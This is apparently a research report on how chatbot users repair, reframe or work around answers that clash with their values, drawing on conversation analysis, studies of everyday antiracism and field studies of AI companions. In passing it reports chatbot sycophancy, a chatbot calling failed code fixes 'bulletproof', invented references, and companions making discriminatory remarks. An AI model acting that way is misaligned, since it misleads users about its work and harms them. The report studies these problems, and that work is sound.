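# How users repair, reframe and work around chatbot answers that clash with their values, and whether training learns from it

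## Background: repair in conversation and how chatbots learn from people

Repair is what people do to fix a problem in a conversation, such as correcting a wrong name, asking "Who?" or explaining that they were only joking. The term comes from conversation analysis, a field between sociology and linguistics in which researchers transcribe recordings of everyday talk in detail and examine how each turn follows from the one before. Some of these researchers now study talk with machines. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 publications on robots, conversational interfaces, self-driving vehicles and similar systems. Most of the studies addressed core topics of conversation analysis such as repair, and miscommunication was one of the three main themes.

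A chatbot can interpret a request correctly and still answer in a way that offends the user or ignores something the user cares about. In this report, a value is something a person or group considers important in life, as distinct from a passing taste. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, makes a similar distinction. Following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, it contrasts shallow preferences, which operate only in specific instances, with deeper principles that guide a person's judgement across many situations. A value clash occurs when a user treats a model's answer as conflicting with the user's values.

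### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for help planning care for a mother who has dementia. The model recommends a care home, "so you can get your life back". The advice may be competent, but the user sees the care as a duty and not a burden, and the phrase implies that anyone in this position would want to be free of it.

Users repair an answer when they tell the model that something in it must change, for example by objecting, "That is not how I see it." They reframe when they ask for a new answer based on other values without calling the last one wrong, as in "Suppose she lives with us. Plan the week." They work around an answer when they get what they need without telling the model what was wrong, whether by closing the window and writing the plan alone, regenerating the answer, switching to another chatbot or editing the text by hand.

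A value correction is a message that repairs or reframes an answer because it clashes with the user's values. An objection is fairly easy to recognise as a value correction. "Suppose she lives with us" is harder to recognise, because a user who had no objection to the first answer and only wanted to compare two arrangements could type the same words.

### Who notices the trouble and who fixes it

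Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks gave the standard account of repair in their 1977 paper *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, based on a large collection of taped conversations. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because much of what they found involved no error, as when a speaker searches for a name. Many real mistakes also passed without comment. They called whatever is being repaired the "trouble source" and concluded that anything in talk can, in principle, become one.

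Their main step was to separate starting a repair from finishing it. Each can be done by the person who produced the trouble source or by someone else, which gives four combinations. The examples below come from their recordings.

| | The original speaker finishes the repair | Someone else finishes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| **The original speaker starts it** | A speaker says "this year", then "I mean this quarter" | A speaker cannot think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts" |
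| **Someone else starts it** | Dan confirms that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?" and Dan says "Well he was" | A speaker says that a group was "playing around", and the listener offers "fooling around" |

Some of these combinations are much more common than others. Speakers mostly fix their own talk, usually before their turn ends. Listeners wait until the speaker has finished, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it. *Repair*, a primer by Albert and de Ruiter (2018), cites timings by the conversation analyst Kobin Kendrick in which turns that start a repair on someone else's talk came 400 to 600 milliseconds slower than ordinary changes of speaker.

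When listeners do step in, they tend to indicate the problem and let the speaker fix it. They can do this more or less precisely. "Huh?" signals a problem without locating it, "Who?" shows that the problem is a reference to a person, "All the what?" marks the exact spot, and "You mean...?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to accept or reject. Listeners often leave the correction to the speaker even when they clearly know the right word. For example, when Ken mentions "that waiter over there", Al answers "Wait-er?", and Ken corrects himself with "Waitress, sorry". Schegloff and colleagues called this overall tendency the preference for self-correction. In their data, listeners rarely correct the speaker outright, and when they do, they often soften the correction with "I think" or present it as a joke.

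They noted one apparent exception, based on passing observation and a little taped material. Adults seem to correct children more freely, and perhaps people do the same with anyone still learning. Users may well see a chatbot as such a learner, and if so, they would soften their corrections less than usual.

In a chat window, the user is in the listener's position. The model's answer contains the trouble source, and the user can first point it out in the follow-up message. Replying "That is not how I see it" starts a repair and leaves the model to finish it. A user who adds "Plan on her staying here" has also supplied much of the repair. A listener's half-second pause gives a human speaker the chance to reconsider, but waiting doesn't help with a chatbot, which normally produces nothing more until the user types.

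### When the reply shows a misunderstanding

People also repair their own earlier words when a reply shows that the listener misunderstood them without realising it. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) calls this third-position repair. In one of its recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing out shelters, and the officer answers that she means the roads.

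Speakers build these repairs from a small stock of parts, which they put in a regular order:

1. An opening "no" or "oh" warns that a repair is coming.
2. If the other person has just apologised or made an excuse, a phrase such as "that's okay" accepts it.
3. A phrase such as "I don't mean that" rejects the mistaken reading.
4. The repair proper, often beginning "I mean", rewords the original remark, contrasts it with the mistaken reading, makes it more specific or explains it.

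Speakers often leave some of these out. Schegloff argued that the opening "no", though it can sound like disagreement, usually is not, because the speaker goes on to repair their own earlier words rather than the other person's.

Chatbot users clearly have reason to make this kind of repair. Suppose the user had asked about "home care" and the model had listed care homes. "No, I mean someone who comes to our house" would be a third-position repair. The trouble source would be the user's own request, and the repair would have nothing to do with values.

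People who are misunderstood do not always correct the misunderstanding. In another of Schegloff's recordings, a woman asks her sister whether the sister's husband, Bud, has gone golfing. The sister thinks the question is about herself and complains that she is not allowed to go boating. The woman sympathises, then asks about Bud again as though for the first time. She gets her answer without telling her sister about the mix-up. A chatbot user does something similar by rewording a request without mentioning that the previous answer missed the point. Schegloff concluded from such cases that the absence of repair does not guarantee that a reply rested on an acceptable understanding, and the same caution applies to chat logs.

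### Understood perfectly, and still unacceptable

"That is not how I see it" fits this scheme badly because there is no misunderstanding to clear up. The model correctly interpreted the request for a care plan, and the user understood the answer but still objects to it.

Schegloff and colleagues expected such objections to be unusual because a listener who can correct a remark has understood it well enough to continue the conversation, and normally does. When a listener stops to correct it anyway, the speaker is likely to hear disagreement as well as correction. By this reasoning, the user's objection is on the border between correction and disagreement.

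In *Managing Problems of Acceptability Through High Rise-Fall Repetitions*, Benjamin and Walker (2013) searched some 400 recordings, about 80 hours of talk, for moments when a listener starts a repair by repeating the speaker's words with a pitch that rises steeply and then falls. In all of the roughly 40 cases they found, the people involved treated the repetition as a claim that the words were wrong, not as a sign of mishearing or confusion. Some of the disputes were about facts, such as who directed a film.

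In one moral case, a woman tells a friend who her housemates will be next year. She has described it as a house of girls, but the last person she lists is "a French guy". The friend repeats the phrase but moves the stress to "guy", making clear that his trouble is with the housemate's sex, not his nationality. She says yes, which would have settled it if he had misheard, but he presses on, "you're having a guy in your girl house". She defends the arrangement first on grounds of safety and then on cultural grounds, and he gives way without agreeing.

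The exchange opens as a repair, but she stands by what she said and they end no closer to agreement. He never says that the arrangement is wrong. Benjamin and Walker infer a moral objection from the way she defends herself and from his failure to deny that he was criticising her. Their reading is careful, but it covers a single case and relies partly on intonation, which typed messages do not have. It shows that people use the tools of repair for moral objections, but not how often they do so.

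The form of a repair is a poor guide to what the trouble is. Benjamin and Walker describe a recording, also discussed by Albert and de Ruiter, in which a child says "put on the light", the mother says "Pardon?", and the child tries again with "please". The mother had heard the request but objected to its lack of politeness. Albert and de Ruiter add that analysts may be unable to determine people's motives for a repair unless those people mention them. A user who types "Try that again" after the care-home answer might be objecting to its view of family duty or to its length.

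People can also mistake a misunderstanding for a disagreement. On an American radio phone-in from the late 1960s, which Schegloff also analysed, a caller insists that American troops are "there" under the United Nations, and the host tells him to check his facts. By the end they are nearly shouting. Later the caller rings back with an almanac, and it emerges that "there" meant Korea to him and Vietnam to the host.

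Calling the user's objection a repair therefore means using the word broadly, so that trouble includes what a person understands but will not accept. The 1977 account allows this, since it excludes nothing from being a trouble source. But its findings come from human conversation and mostly concern problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. They are evidence about corrections in general and, apart from the housemate and the missing "please", include little about values. The same patterns may not hold when a user's values are at stake.

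### How chatbots learn from people

A user's objection can change the rest of the conversation because the model processes it before producing the next answer. Changing how the model answers other people takes further training, which depends on what data the developer collects and uses.

Sharma and colleagues describe how chatbots are usually trained. The developer first trains a large language model on a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, then shapes the model into an assistant. For years this relied mainly on human feedback, and the common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, or rate a single answer, for instance with a thumbs-up. The developer uses these judgments, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model (Sharma and colleagues call it a preference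 model), to score answers as those people would. The chatbot then answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The people who made the original choices don't have to see these later answers, because the reward model scores them instead. It can only reward what it learned from those choices. If a rater compares the care-home answer with a plan for keeping the mother at home and picks the plan, the developer has a record of which answer won. Unless someone asked why, that record won't show whether duty was the reason.

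Chatbots also no longer learn from human judgements alone. According to Sharma and colleagues, by 2026 developers often train them on synthetic data as well, which here means text that a model generates from published principles. OpenAI calls its document of principles a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Human feedback is still central, but it is one signal among several. If a chatbot stops telling carers that they can get their lives back, the cause might be thousands of ratings, or a sentence about respecting users' values in its developer's principles.

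### Two meanings of "preference"

Conversation analysis and machine learning use the word "preference" differently. In conversation analysis, it describes how talk is organised. Schegloff and colleagues say they use it for features of turns and sequences, not for people's motivations. A dispreferred response, such as a disagreement, is one that speakers usually delay, soften or explain, even when they are eager to give it. In machine learning, a preference is a record of what somebody picked or how they rated it.

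Suppose the user writes, "Sorry, I may not have been clear, but that isn't quite how I see it." A conversation analyst would call this a dispreferred response because it includes an apology and hedging, whether or not the user minded objecting. If the user then sees two new answers and clicks on one, the developer has a preference in the other sense of the word. Neither kind of preference is a value. The user might click on a second care-home answer because it is shorter and better laid out, and still believe that children should look after their mother.

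## How people respond when someone's talk offends their values

Two studies of responses to racist remarks offer more evidence than the single exchange about the French housemate. They used recordings of real conversations, whereas earlier research on how ordinary people challenge racism relied on interviews, diaries and hypothetical scenarios. The listeners treat the remarks as morally wrong, so these are clashes of values, but the studies cover only clashes between people over race.

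### Giving the speaker a chance to back down

In *Everyday Antiracism in Action*, Whitehead (2015) drew on more than 120 hours of call-in programmes from three South African radio stations, mostly from 2008. Race came up in over 620 stretches of talk. In 53 cases, a listener distanced themselves from the speaker, which Whitehead calls a disaffiliative response, and made clear that the racial content was the reason.

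Dispreferred responses typically come with delays and hedges, which signal to the speaker that disagreement is coming. The speaker then has time to soften or withdraw the remark before anyone openly objects.

In one call, the topic is a newspaper column about colonialism that earlier callers have condemned as racist. A caller named Grant says that Africa "isn't the only third world country that benefited from colonialism". The host could agree or disagree here, but he says nothing for a full second. Grant then makes a bigger claim, that "a lot of countries" benefited, and lists some. After another half second of silence, he starts to retreat, saying that white countries helped others develop but also caused problems. The host is silent for another 0.6 seconds, and Grant adds that he is Chinese and is "not defending the white people or anything". He ends with "the fact is the fact, huh?",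 which invites agreement. The host says "Mm", then "Mokay", and thanks him for calling.

The host never says that anything is wrong, but Whitehead reads his silences as signs of disagreement to come. The best evidence for this is that Grant responds to them by denying that he is defending white people, though nobody on the line has accused him of it. The host might also have been waiting for Grant to finish. Whitehead argues that this ambiguity is useful because it lets Grant revise his position without either man acknowledging a problem. Grant revises only part of it, though, and still insists on "the fact".

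A hedged response states disagreement but leaves the speaker a way out. In a discussion of violence against women, another caller says that non-white South Africans, among whom he counts himself, "have a different attitude towards females". The host pauses briefly, says "well" and restarts his sentence several times. He then cites a study by an advocacy group, People Opposing Women Abuse, which found such violence to be as common in Sandton as in Soweto, two contrasting areas of Johannesburg. He says it is not a matter of white or black, or of rich or poor. The host thus bases his disagreement on someone else's research and rejects a range of explanations instead of singling out the caller's. Before the host has finished, the caller gives way and judges his own remark more harshly than the host did, saying "Okay I was stereotypical."

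### When the speaker does not back down

Whitehead reports that the response left the speaker an opening like this in a large majority of cases, and that speakers typically took it. Whitehead does not say how many did.

One caller, Millie, complains that buses are overcrowding suburban schools by bringing in children from the "black townships". The host waits a moment and replies, "but I mean people have to go to school". He leaves race out of his answer, which gives Millie a chance to drop it too, but she repeats that the buses carry "black children, from the black areas" into "erstwhile white areas". This time the host talks over her. He says he is sorry and begins to object to the phrase "black areas", but before he can finish she says, "Yes I'm a racist." He replies that in that case he won't talk to her any more, and cuts her off while she is still protesting.

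His first response came late and didn't address the racial point, but his second came early and addressed it directly. Disagreement sounds stronger when it is as quick and direct as agreement usually is, and speakers can use this to show how serious the matter is.

In another call, Jay complains that a youth leader of the ruling party spoke offensively about Indian students, and the host sympathises. Jay then says that "the African community" are brought up with hate and without a father's care. The host objects before Jay has quite finished, saying "Ah no, I think that's going a little too far". He tells Jay that nobody can generalise like that and that "we all know that", and he seems to have disconnected the line by then. But he also says "with respect", accepts that Jay has a real grievance and explains his objection.

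Whitehead explains this mixture with the idea of cross-cutting preferences, where a remark does two things at once and the response that is easy for one may be awkward for the other. A friend who says "I'm a terrible cook" is giving an opinion, which is usually easier to agree with, but is also running themselves down, which calls for disagreement. Racist remarks create a similar conflict. Objecting strains the relationship and comes close to an accusation of racism, which many people treat as an offence in itself. Agreeing, or letting the remark pass, can make the listener look complicit, especially in front of an audience.

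Radio hosts always have an audience, control the phone line, and see policing extreme views as part of their job. Whitehead collected only cases in which somebody responded disapprovingly, so we can't tell from these 53 cases how often racist remarks go unchallenged. The cases are good evidence of the methods people use, but weak evidence of how common each method is outside a studio.

### Echoing a remark in a more extreme form

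Friends have more to lose from a confrontation. Robles (2015), in *Extreme Case (Re)formulation as a Practice for Making Hearably-Racist Talk Repairable*, describes a practice in which a listener jokingly repeats a remark in a more extreme form, so that the speaker can hear what is wrong with it. Robles drew on more than 50 hours of audio and video recordings from three American states, including home movies, interviews and everyday conversation. Someone explicitly named a racial category in 26 instances, seven of which were relevant to this practice.

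In one recording, Christa has a sweet tea from McDonald's, and her friend Jill tells her that she is "so like Mexican". Christa answers that Mexicans don't drink tea, "they drink beer". Jill laughs and exaggerates the claim, saying "all they drink is beer", and in the morning too. Robles, who was there, adds "with the morning's newspaper". Jill says, "They don't read," and Christa says quietly, "I didn't say that."

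Each addition makes Christa's stereotype harder to defend. "All" turns a remark about what Mexicans drink into a claim that they drink nothing else, and the mention of morning suggests alcoholism. The line about reading adds an insult Christa never made. Her protest shows that she hears the jokes as versions of her own remark and finds them too extreme. She does not take back what she said about beer, so this is a partial repair at most.

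Selina, a student in another recording, changes her words more clearly. She complains that her dormitory smells funny "cuz of the Chinese people", swears under her breath, and explains that she means their food. Her friend Bill asks whether it smells of fried chicken anywhere, and another friend, Geoff, asks whether it smells like black people. They substitute a stereotype with a longer public history of racism in the United States, which suggests that talking about food instead of people has not solved the problem. Selina calls them terrible. Geoff points out that she was the one making fun of Chinese people, and she retreats again, saying that "their food sometimes", when cooked, "is a little stinky".

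Asking Christa why she thinks Mexicans drink only beer would have raised the same issue, but Robles argues that it would have threatened Christa's reputation more than the echo did, interrupted the conversation for longer and sounded like the start of an argument. An echo lets friends show they noticed that a remark sounded racist and then carry on talking.

The drawback is that the racism is treated as a slip in wording rather than an attitude the speaker may hold. Robles acknowledges that critics could see this as a way to avoid taking a serious issue seriously. The clip that first drew her to the subject shows how little an objection can change. As Robles recounts in a blog post, a woman starts to say something about Mexicans and tries to take it back, apparently because her friend has a Mexican boyfriend. The friend never seriously criticizes her and ends up joining in mocking the boyfriend.

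The people in these recordings knew each other well and knew they were being recorded, which may have made them more willing to object. Robles finds it hard to imagine the practice in an institutional setting.

### Answering as though the remark had been decent

A listener can also redirect a conversation without marking anything as wrong. In *Bending as Counterspeech*, the philosophers Caponetto and Cepollaro (2022) propose a strategy they call bending, in which the listener understands a bigoted remark but answers as if the speaker had said something better. They base the proposal on invented scenarios, not recordings, so it does not show how often people do this or how often it works.

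In their main scenario, colleagues are deciding whom to invite to a graduate event. Jason says, "My supervisor would avoid inviting, you know, affirmative action students", implying they should do the same. Anna replies, "I know. It's terrible how racist some professors are around here". Jason is briefly taken aback, then mumbles "yeah", and nobody takes up his suggestion. In another scenario, Brown asks Zheng where she is from, meaning her ancestry. She says Washington, D.C., and asks whether he isn't from there too.

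Bending works only if the speaker goes along with it. If Jason insists that he meant to exclude those students, Anna's move fails. If he agrees or stays silent, then on Caponetto and Cepollaro's account he has complained about racism, whatever he intended. They distinguish the official record of a conversation from what each person privately remembers. The record now contains a complaint about racist professors, but Jason's colleagues may still remember his suggestion and keep him off the equality committee.

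The alternative, which philosophers call blocking, is to bring the hidden suggestion into the open and reject it: "Are you suggesting we do the same? That's off the table." Blocking starts a confrontation. The person who does it may have to explain why excluding students is wrong, and that question becomes the topic of the meeting. Bending avoids this, which could matter a great deal to someone junior or to the target of the remark.

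However, bending is unfair to the speaker because it deliberately twists their words, and Caponetto and Cepollaro accept the description "gentle bullying". It protects the speaker's reputation when others might prefer to expose the bigotry, and it is unlikely to change the speaker's mind. It also takes quick thinking, and some remarks are too blatant to bend.

Bending is a form of reframing, and a chatbot user could do it too. The user who was told to "get your life back" might reply, "Yes, I want a life with room for her in it. What help could come to the house?" Most reframing needs less pretence. For example, a user who types "Suppose she lives with us" has not misrepresented the model's answer.

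### Finding reasons for an answer

Before people object to an answer, they have to decide what it meant, and they can interpret it very generously. The sociologist Garfinkel (2019) described an experiment that shows an extreme case of this in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)*. He wrote the paper for a congress in 1959, and the full version was published in 2019.

Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that the psychiatry department was exploring new ways to give advice on personal problems. Each student spoke over an intercom to an experimenter in the next room, who posed as a trainee counsellor. The student described a serious problem and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer the student unplugged the intercom and recorded comments in private. The answers had nothing to do with the questions, because Garfinkel had set their order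 beforehand with a table of random numbers. Half were yes and half were no, and students who asked the same number of questions got the same series.

All ten students completed the exchange without difficulty and could summarise the advice at the end. They typically heard each yes or no as an answer to their question and felt they could tell what the counsellor had in mind.

One Jewish student was dating a gentile girl and suspected that his father disapproved. When the counsellor said he shouldn't go on seeing her, he reasoned that an outsider might notice things he had missed. Two questions later, the counsellor told him he should keep dating her even if his father only pretended to approve. The student was surprised, and decided that perhaps the counsellor didn't know what his father was like. Afterwards he said the answers "had a lot of meaning to me".

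The second student whose session Garfinkel prints in full was failing physics. The first nine answers he received were identical to those given to the student with the girlfriend, and he too found advice in them. Early on, the counsellor said that he could get a physics degree, and later that he couldn't. Just before the later answer, the counsellor had told him, also at random, that he would never develop good study habits. He then asked whether, "on the basis of this", a degree was still possible, so his question already contained a reason for the answer to change.

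Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. People treat what they hear as evidence of an underlying pattern, such as a counsellor's considered view of their problem, and then use that pattern to interpret what they hear next. The experiment had no comparison group, and the students had good reason to expect sensible advice, so it does not show how generously people would interpret a source they trust less.

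The experiment includes a disagreement over values, though it was not about offence. The first student asked whether he should tell his girlfriend about the trouble at home, and the counsellor said no. While the intercom was unplugged and the counsellor could not hear him, the student said, "I personally feel that it is only right to tell her." He then plugged it back in and asked his next question, which was about marriage.

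### What should carry over to a chatbot

None of these examples involves a chatbot, so what follows is prediction. Users will probably almost never use silence to show disapproval, because a pause conveys nothing to a chatbot. They will have to put into words the kind of hint that Grant took from his host's silence.

Users are also likely to soften their objections less with a chatbot, because most of the reasons for softening are missing. No friendship is at risk, the model does not take offence, and nobody needs to protect its reputation. Some users will probably stay polite out of habit. But users are also under less pressure to object. The radio hosts had to object partly because silence in front of an audience could look like agreement, and chatbot users rarely have an audience. Cross-cutting preferences should therefore matter less on both sides, which would make objections blunter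 and leave more of the offensive answers unchallenged.

The hardening that Millie met with should carry over to chatbots better. It depended on her repeating the offensive part after the host had given her a chance to drop it, and a model can also repeat the offensive part in its second answer. A user who first wrote "that isn't quite how I see it" may well then write "stop telling me to put her in a home". However, the host ended the call after two attempts, and closing a chat window is even easier, so many of these exchanges could be very short.

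Echoing loses some of its force with a chatbot. Christa's friends were laughing at her, and she had a reason to care what they thought. Typed irony also lacks the laughter and tone of voice that mark it as a joke, so a user who writes "Right, because nobody who looks after her mother has a life" is relying on the model to recognise the sarcasm. But this sentence states the assumption that caused offence, so it can give the model more information than a vague complaint like "try again".

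Bending should be easier with a chatbot, because it only requires the speaker to go along with it, and a chatbot has no pride in its original meaning. The user gets a useful answer, and the stored conversation looks as if nothing went wrong.

Garfinkel's finding is the most likely to hold for chatbots, because his students found meaning in answers with no intention behind them. In the late 1960s he studied ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users also found its scripted replies meaningful. His students believed a person was advising them, whereas today's users know they are dealing with a program and have their own theories about why it gives offensive answers. But a user who decides that the model recommended a care home only because it had no information about her family is excusing it, much as the student excused his counsellor. She may then add some details about her mother and ask again,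 without mentioning that the first answer offended her.

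## What users do when a chatbot's answer clashes with their values

In two field studies, researchers have asked chatbot users how they deal with value clashes. One study covered users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. These users argued, pleaded and lost their tempers, sometimes for hours. The other study covered academics who use chatbots as research assistants. They mostly reworded their requests, and some concluded that the right response was to leave the chatbot alone.

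### Offensive remarks from companions

Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms about discriminatory remarks by AI companions. They then interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints and had tried to correct a companion. The participants had more than six months' experience with AI companions and used them at least five hours a week. They were 18 to 38 years old, and half lived in China. In interviews of one to two hours, they described what had happened, then returned to the same companion and tried to correct it while thinking aloud.

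Misogyny came up in 48 of the posts and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30. Other complaints concerned appearance, disability, race and poverty. One Reddit user had told a companion that they were disabled, and during an argument it threw their crutches out of the window. Another companion rejected a man's courtship because he was poor, then declared its love when he typed that, years later, he had become a billionaire.

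In cases like these, the companion had followed the conversation well enough, but what it said was the problem, as with the friend who objected to a man in a "girl house". Users do not always object to prejudiced remarks. One woman said that when she chooses to chat with a playboy character, she generally doesn't mind his prejudices and finds they suit him. Another, whose companion played a man from Chinese history, was unsure whether she should teach him about gender equality.

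### Seven strategies

Fan and colleagues sorted the interviewees' responses into seven strategies. All but one of the 20 used at least two.

| Strategy | Interviewees | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Backtrack, regenerate or rewrite | 6 backtracked and 6 regenerated or rewrote (11 people in all) | Deleted part of the conversation, asked for another answer, or typed a better one in its place |
| Give low scores | 9 | Clicked "dislike" or gave one star, sometimes with detailed reasons |
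| Reason and preach | 11 | Explained why the remark was wrong, often like a teacher or parent |
| Persuade gently | 6 | Kept their own language kind and appealed to the companion's sympathy |
| Express anger | 7 | Told the companion how offended they were, hoping for an apology |
| Change the character's settings | 8 | Rewrote its personality, backstory or sample dialogue |
| Step out of the role-play | At least 4 (no total given) | Spoke to the companion outside the story, or hinted at a change within it |

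The counts are best read as minimums. For example, the seven interviewees counted under anger do not include two who argued with a companion for hours or a third who lost their temper with one.

Some of these strategies resemble what people do with each other. One interviewee compared reasoning with a companion to "teaching a naughty child", which fits Schegloff and colleagues' observation that adults correct learners quite freely. Yet companion users also softened their objections, perhaps because they felt they had a relationship to protect. One user's example was "I know you feel wronged, but you can't talk like that", followed by a request that the companion consider the user's feelings.

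Users also have strategies that are impossible in ordinary conversation. A user who clicks "rewrite" can replace the offensive line with an apology in the companion's voice, such as "I'm sorry, I know I was wrong", and so write the companion's self-correction for it. One man did something similar within the story by objecting to a remark, then adding in brackets that the companion looked confused but seemed to be realising its mistake.

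Users who step out of the role-play borrow a convention from online role-playing communities, where "OOC", for "out of character", marks a comment from the player rather than the character. One woman put "OOC" in brackets, asked the companion not to repeat such statements and suggested returning to the storyline. This let her complain without turning the story into an argument. Arguing is clearly a repair and regenerating the answer is a workaround, but hints and new settings are harder to classify.

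### Machine, baby or role-player

The interviewees explained the offensive remarks with what Fan and colleagues call folk theories. Seventeen saw the companion as a machine and blamed its training data, its design or its developers' prejudices. All 20 also saw it as a baby, easily led and in need of patient teaching. Several worried that malicious users were corrupting it, "like bad parents". Eleven saw it as a role-player (a "cosplayer" in the paper) whose prejudices came from the character it was playing. On this view, a companion playing an emperor or a domineering chief executive would naturally look down on people.

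Fan and colleagues link each theory users hold about a companion to a group of strategies. People who see the companion as a machine would regenerate answers or give them low scores. People who see it as a baby would reason with it, persuade it or show anger, and people who see it as a role-player would change the settings or step out of the story. They warn that the link is loose, because one person can hold different theories about different companions and does not always choose the matching strategy.

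The study's lists of who held each theory and who used each strategy match better than this warning suggests. All 17 people with the machine theory used at least one technical strategy, and the other three used none. Ten of the 11 people with the role-player theory changed the settings or stepped out of the story, and nobody else is reported to have done so. But this doesn't help much in predicting what someone will do about a particular remark. Everyone held the baby theory and argued in some way, so that theory doesn't distinguish one user from another. Nineteen people held at least two theories, and nine held all three. One woman, who had held a virtual wedding with her companion, backtracked, gave low scores, reasoned with it, got angry and changed its settings.

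The match between the theories and the strategies may also result partly from the method. The same researchers identified both from the same interviews, and a person who describes clicking "regenerate" is likely to talk about software as well.

The baby theory is partly right. Patient teaching can change a model's later answers in the same conversation, but changing its answers elsewhere requires further training. This fits the experience of one woman, who said that gentle conversation had gradually made her companion kinder, until her words accounted for 80% of its personality and its original description for 20%. When she used a new account, the same companion made discriminatory remarks again.

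People who use ordinary chatbots have theories too. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They used 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users resented sycophancy as dishonest, while others found it comforting, so only part of this evidence concerns value clashes.

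Many of these users thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people using it. A few blamed RLHF, saying that human raters reward answers that agree with them. Others blamed users, saying either that the model mirrors whoever is typing or that everyone's liking for praise shapes it. One user believed ChatGPT guesses what people want to hear, so they advised asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning that a banana had made you feel ill.

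Knowing how a system works does not necessarily stop its answers from hurting. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, adding features such as long-term memory and scheduled messages. Most of their difficulties were technical faults rather than value clashes. One woman saw her companion's failures to remember her as engineering problems, but they still hurt. She told the companion this and, in the same conversation, discussed with it how to change the design.

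### What worked and what it cost

According to the interviewees in the study by Fan and colleagues, no strategy worked reliably. Backtracking removed the remark but not the tendency behind it. One woman said that her companion would always soon say something unpleasant again, and that she might one day become exhausted and give up on it. Stepping out of the story often produced a quick apology, but one person who tried this thought that the character's underlying bias remained.

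Changing the settings seemed to help more. One man found discriminatory remarks less likely after he added descriptions about respecting women and being polite. Another interviewee cautioned that a companion may keep imitating offensive remarks from earlier in the conversation even after its settings change. One man thought that a single low rating might do little but that many could reduce offensive answers, though he had no way of checking what the developer did with the ratings.

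Interviewees generally trusted reasoning and gentle persuasion most. One man said the effect of teaching usually lasts a long time, but it takes patience, like raising a child. Another interviewee described companions that argued at first and then yielded until they fully agreed with her, "unlike some stubborn people". That could be a lasting change, or the companions may simply have been agreeing with the user.

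Arguments could also go badly. One woman spent several hours calling her companion a male chauvinist and telling it not to look down on others. Its attitude didn't change, and she ended up "mentally and physically exhausted". A second interviewee had a similar experience, and Fan and colleagues report that both suffered significant psychological harm. A third got the result they wanted by losing their temper, but still felt indignant afterwards.

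Backtracking takes much less effort, but it deletes shared history. Two users objected to this but had used the feature anyway. One interviewee, who typically talks to the same companion for about three months, said erasing their conversations would destroy happy memories and a bond they had worked hard to build. The woman who had held the virtual wedding asked whether anyone would make a boyfriend forget several months together because of something he said in anger.

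All of this evidence reflects how well people felt the strategies worked, mostly in the short term. Nobody tried different strategies on the same companion under the same conditions. A user who backtracks, then reasons, then changes the settings can't easily tell which step helped, or whether the next answer would have been inoffensive anyway.

### Research assistants

In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues worked with 12 researchers from fields including machine learning, design, the humanities and communication studies. Two weeks before a workshop, each participant received a "misalignment diary" for noting any moment when a chatbot's response didn't fit the situation or didn't feel right. In each entry, they recorded what they had asked the chatbot to do, where its response went wrong, what they did about it and how the exchange ended. The participants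 then met in four groups of three, for about three hours, to discuss why the incidents mattered and what they would like to be able to do about them.

Many of the incidents were plain mistakes. Chatbots invented authors, quotations and links, and garbled the information in figures. One participant complained that ChatGPT called its corrections to code "bulletproof" when they didn't work. Another spent longer asking for a drawing than it would have taken to make one.

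Other incidents involved values more clearly. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another was designing a study and asked what to do if its participants became distressed. ChatGPT suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis went against the study's lived-experience approach. The advice was relevant, but it put completeness ahead of the safety of vulnerable people.

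The participants usually responded by giving more detailed instructions. One asked for a shorter answer without "redundant pretentious words". The researcher planning the study added articles and authors and told the model to forget certain terms. Another participant stated their request more directly, with "a bit of angry wording". One started a new session to keep earlier material from affecting the answer, and thought this made the answer less contradictory. The group with the most technical expertise was more willing to experiment.

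Others did nothing, including the researcher planning the study, who said they knew no prompting tricks and had little interest in learning any. A few participants reported getting what they wanted, sometimes after putting a lot of effort into the original request. Arzberger and colleagues do not count the incidents or the responses, so their study shows the range of responses but not how common each was.

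### When a clash looks like an ordinary mistake

The companion users could usually say straight away that a remark had insulted women, gay people, poor people or the users themselves. The researchers rarely named a value in their diaries. They spoke of research integrity, reliability and intellectual humility, or of personal commitments such as care, respect and sustainability, only when the workshop facilitators asked what had been at stake.

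This could mean that values lie behind many complaints that look purely practical. A researcher may dislike an invented reference both because it is a nuisance and because passing it on would be dishonest. But the workshop was designed to connect mistakes with values, and participants often found the connection difficult to make. Some of the incidents may have been mistakes that didn't involve values.

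Neither study can show what proportion of value clashes look like ordinary failures. Fan and colleagues collected only complaints about discrimination, and Arzberger and colleagues used a definition broad enough to include a faulty diagram. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) instead counted problems in conversations containing 593 chatbot outputs. The most frequent problems fell under a value the paper calls attentivity, largely because the chatbot forgot or repeated what it had already said.

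In one of these conversations, the chatbot suggested becoming a teacher to a user who had said they no longer wanted to teach. The user might think the chatbot had ignored what they said about how they wanted to live, though an observer could attribute the suggestion to the chatbot's poor memory.

### Why companion users persist

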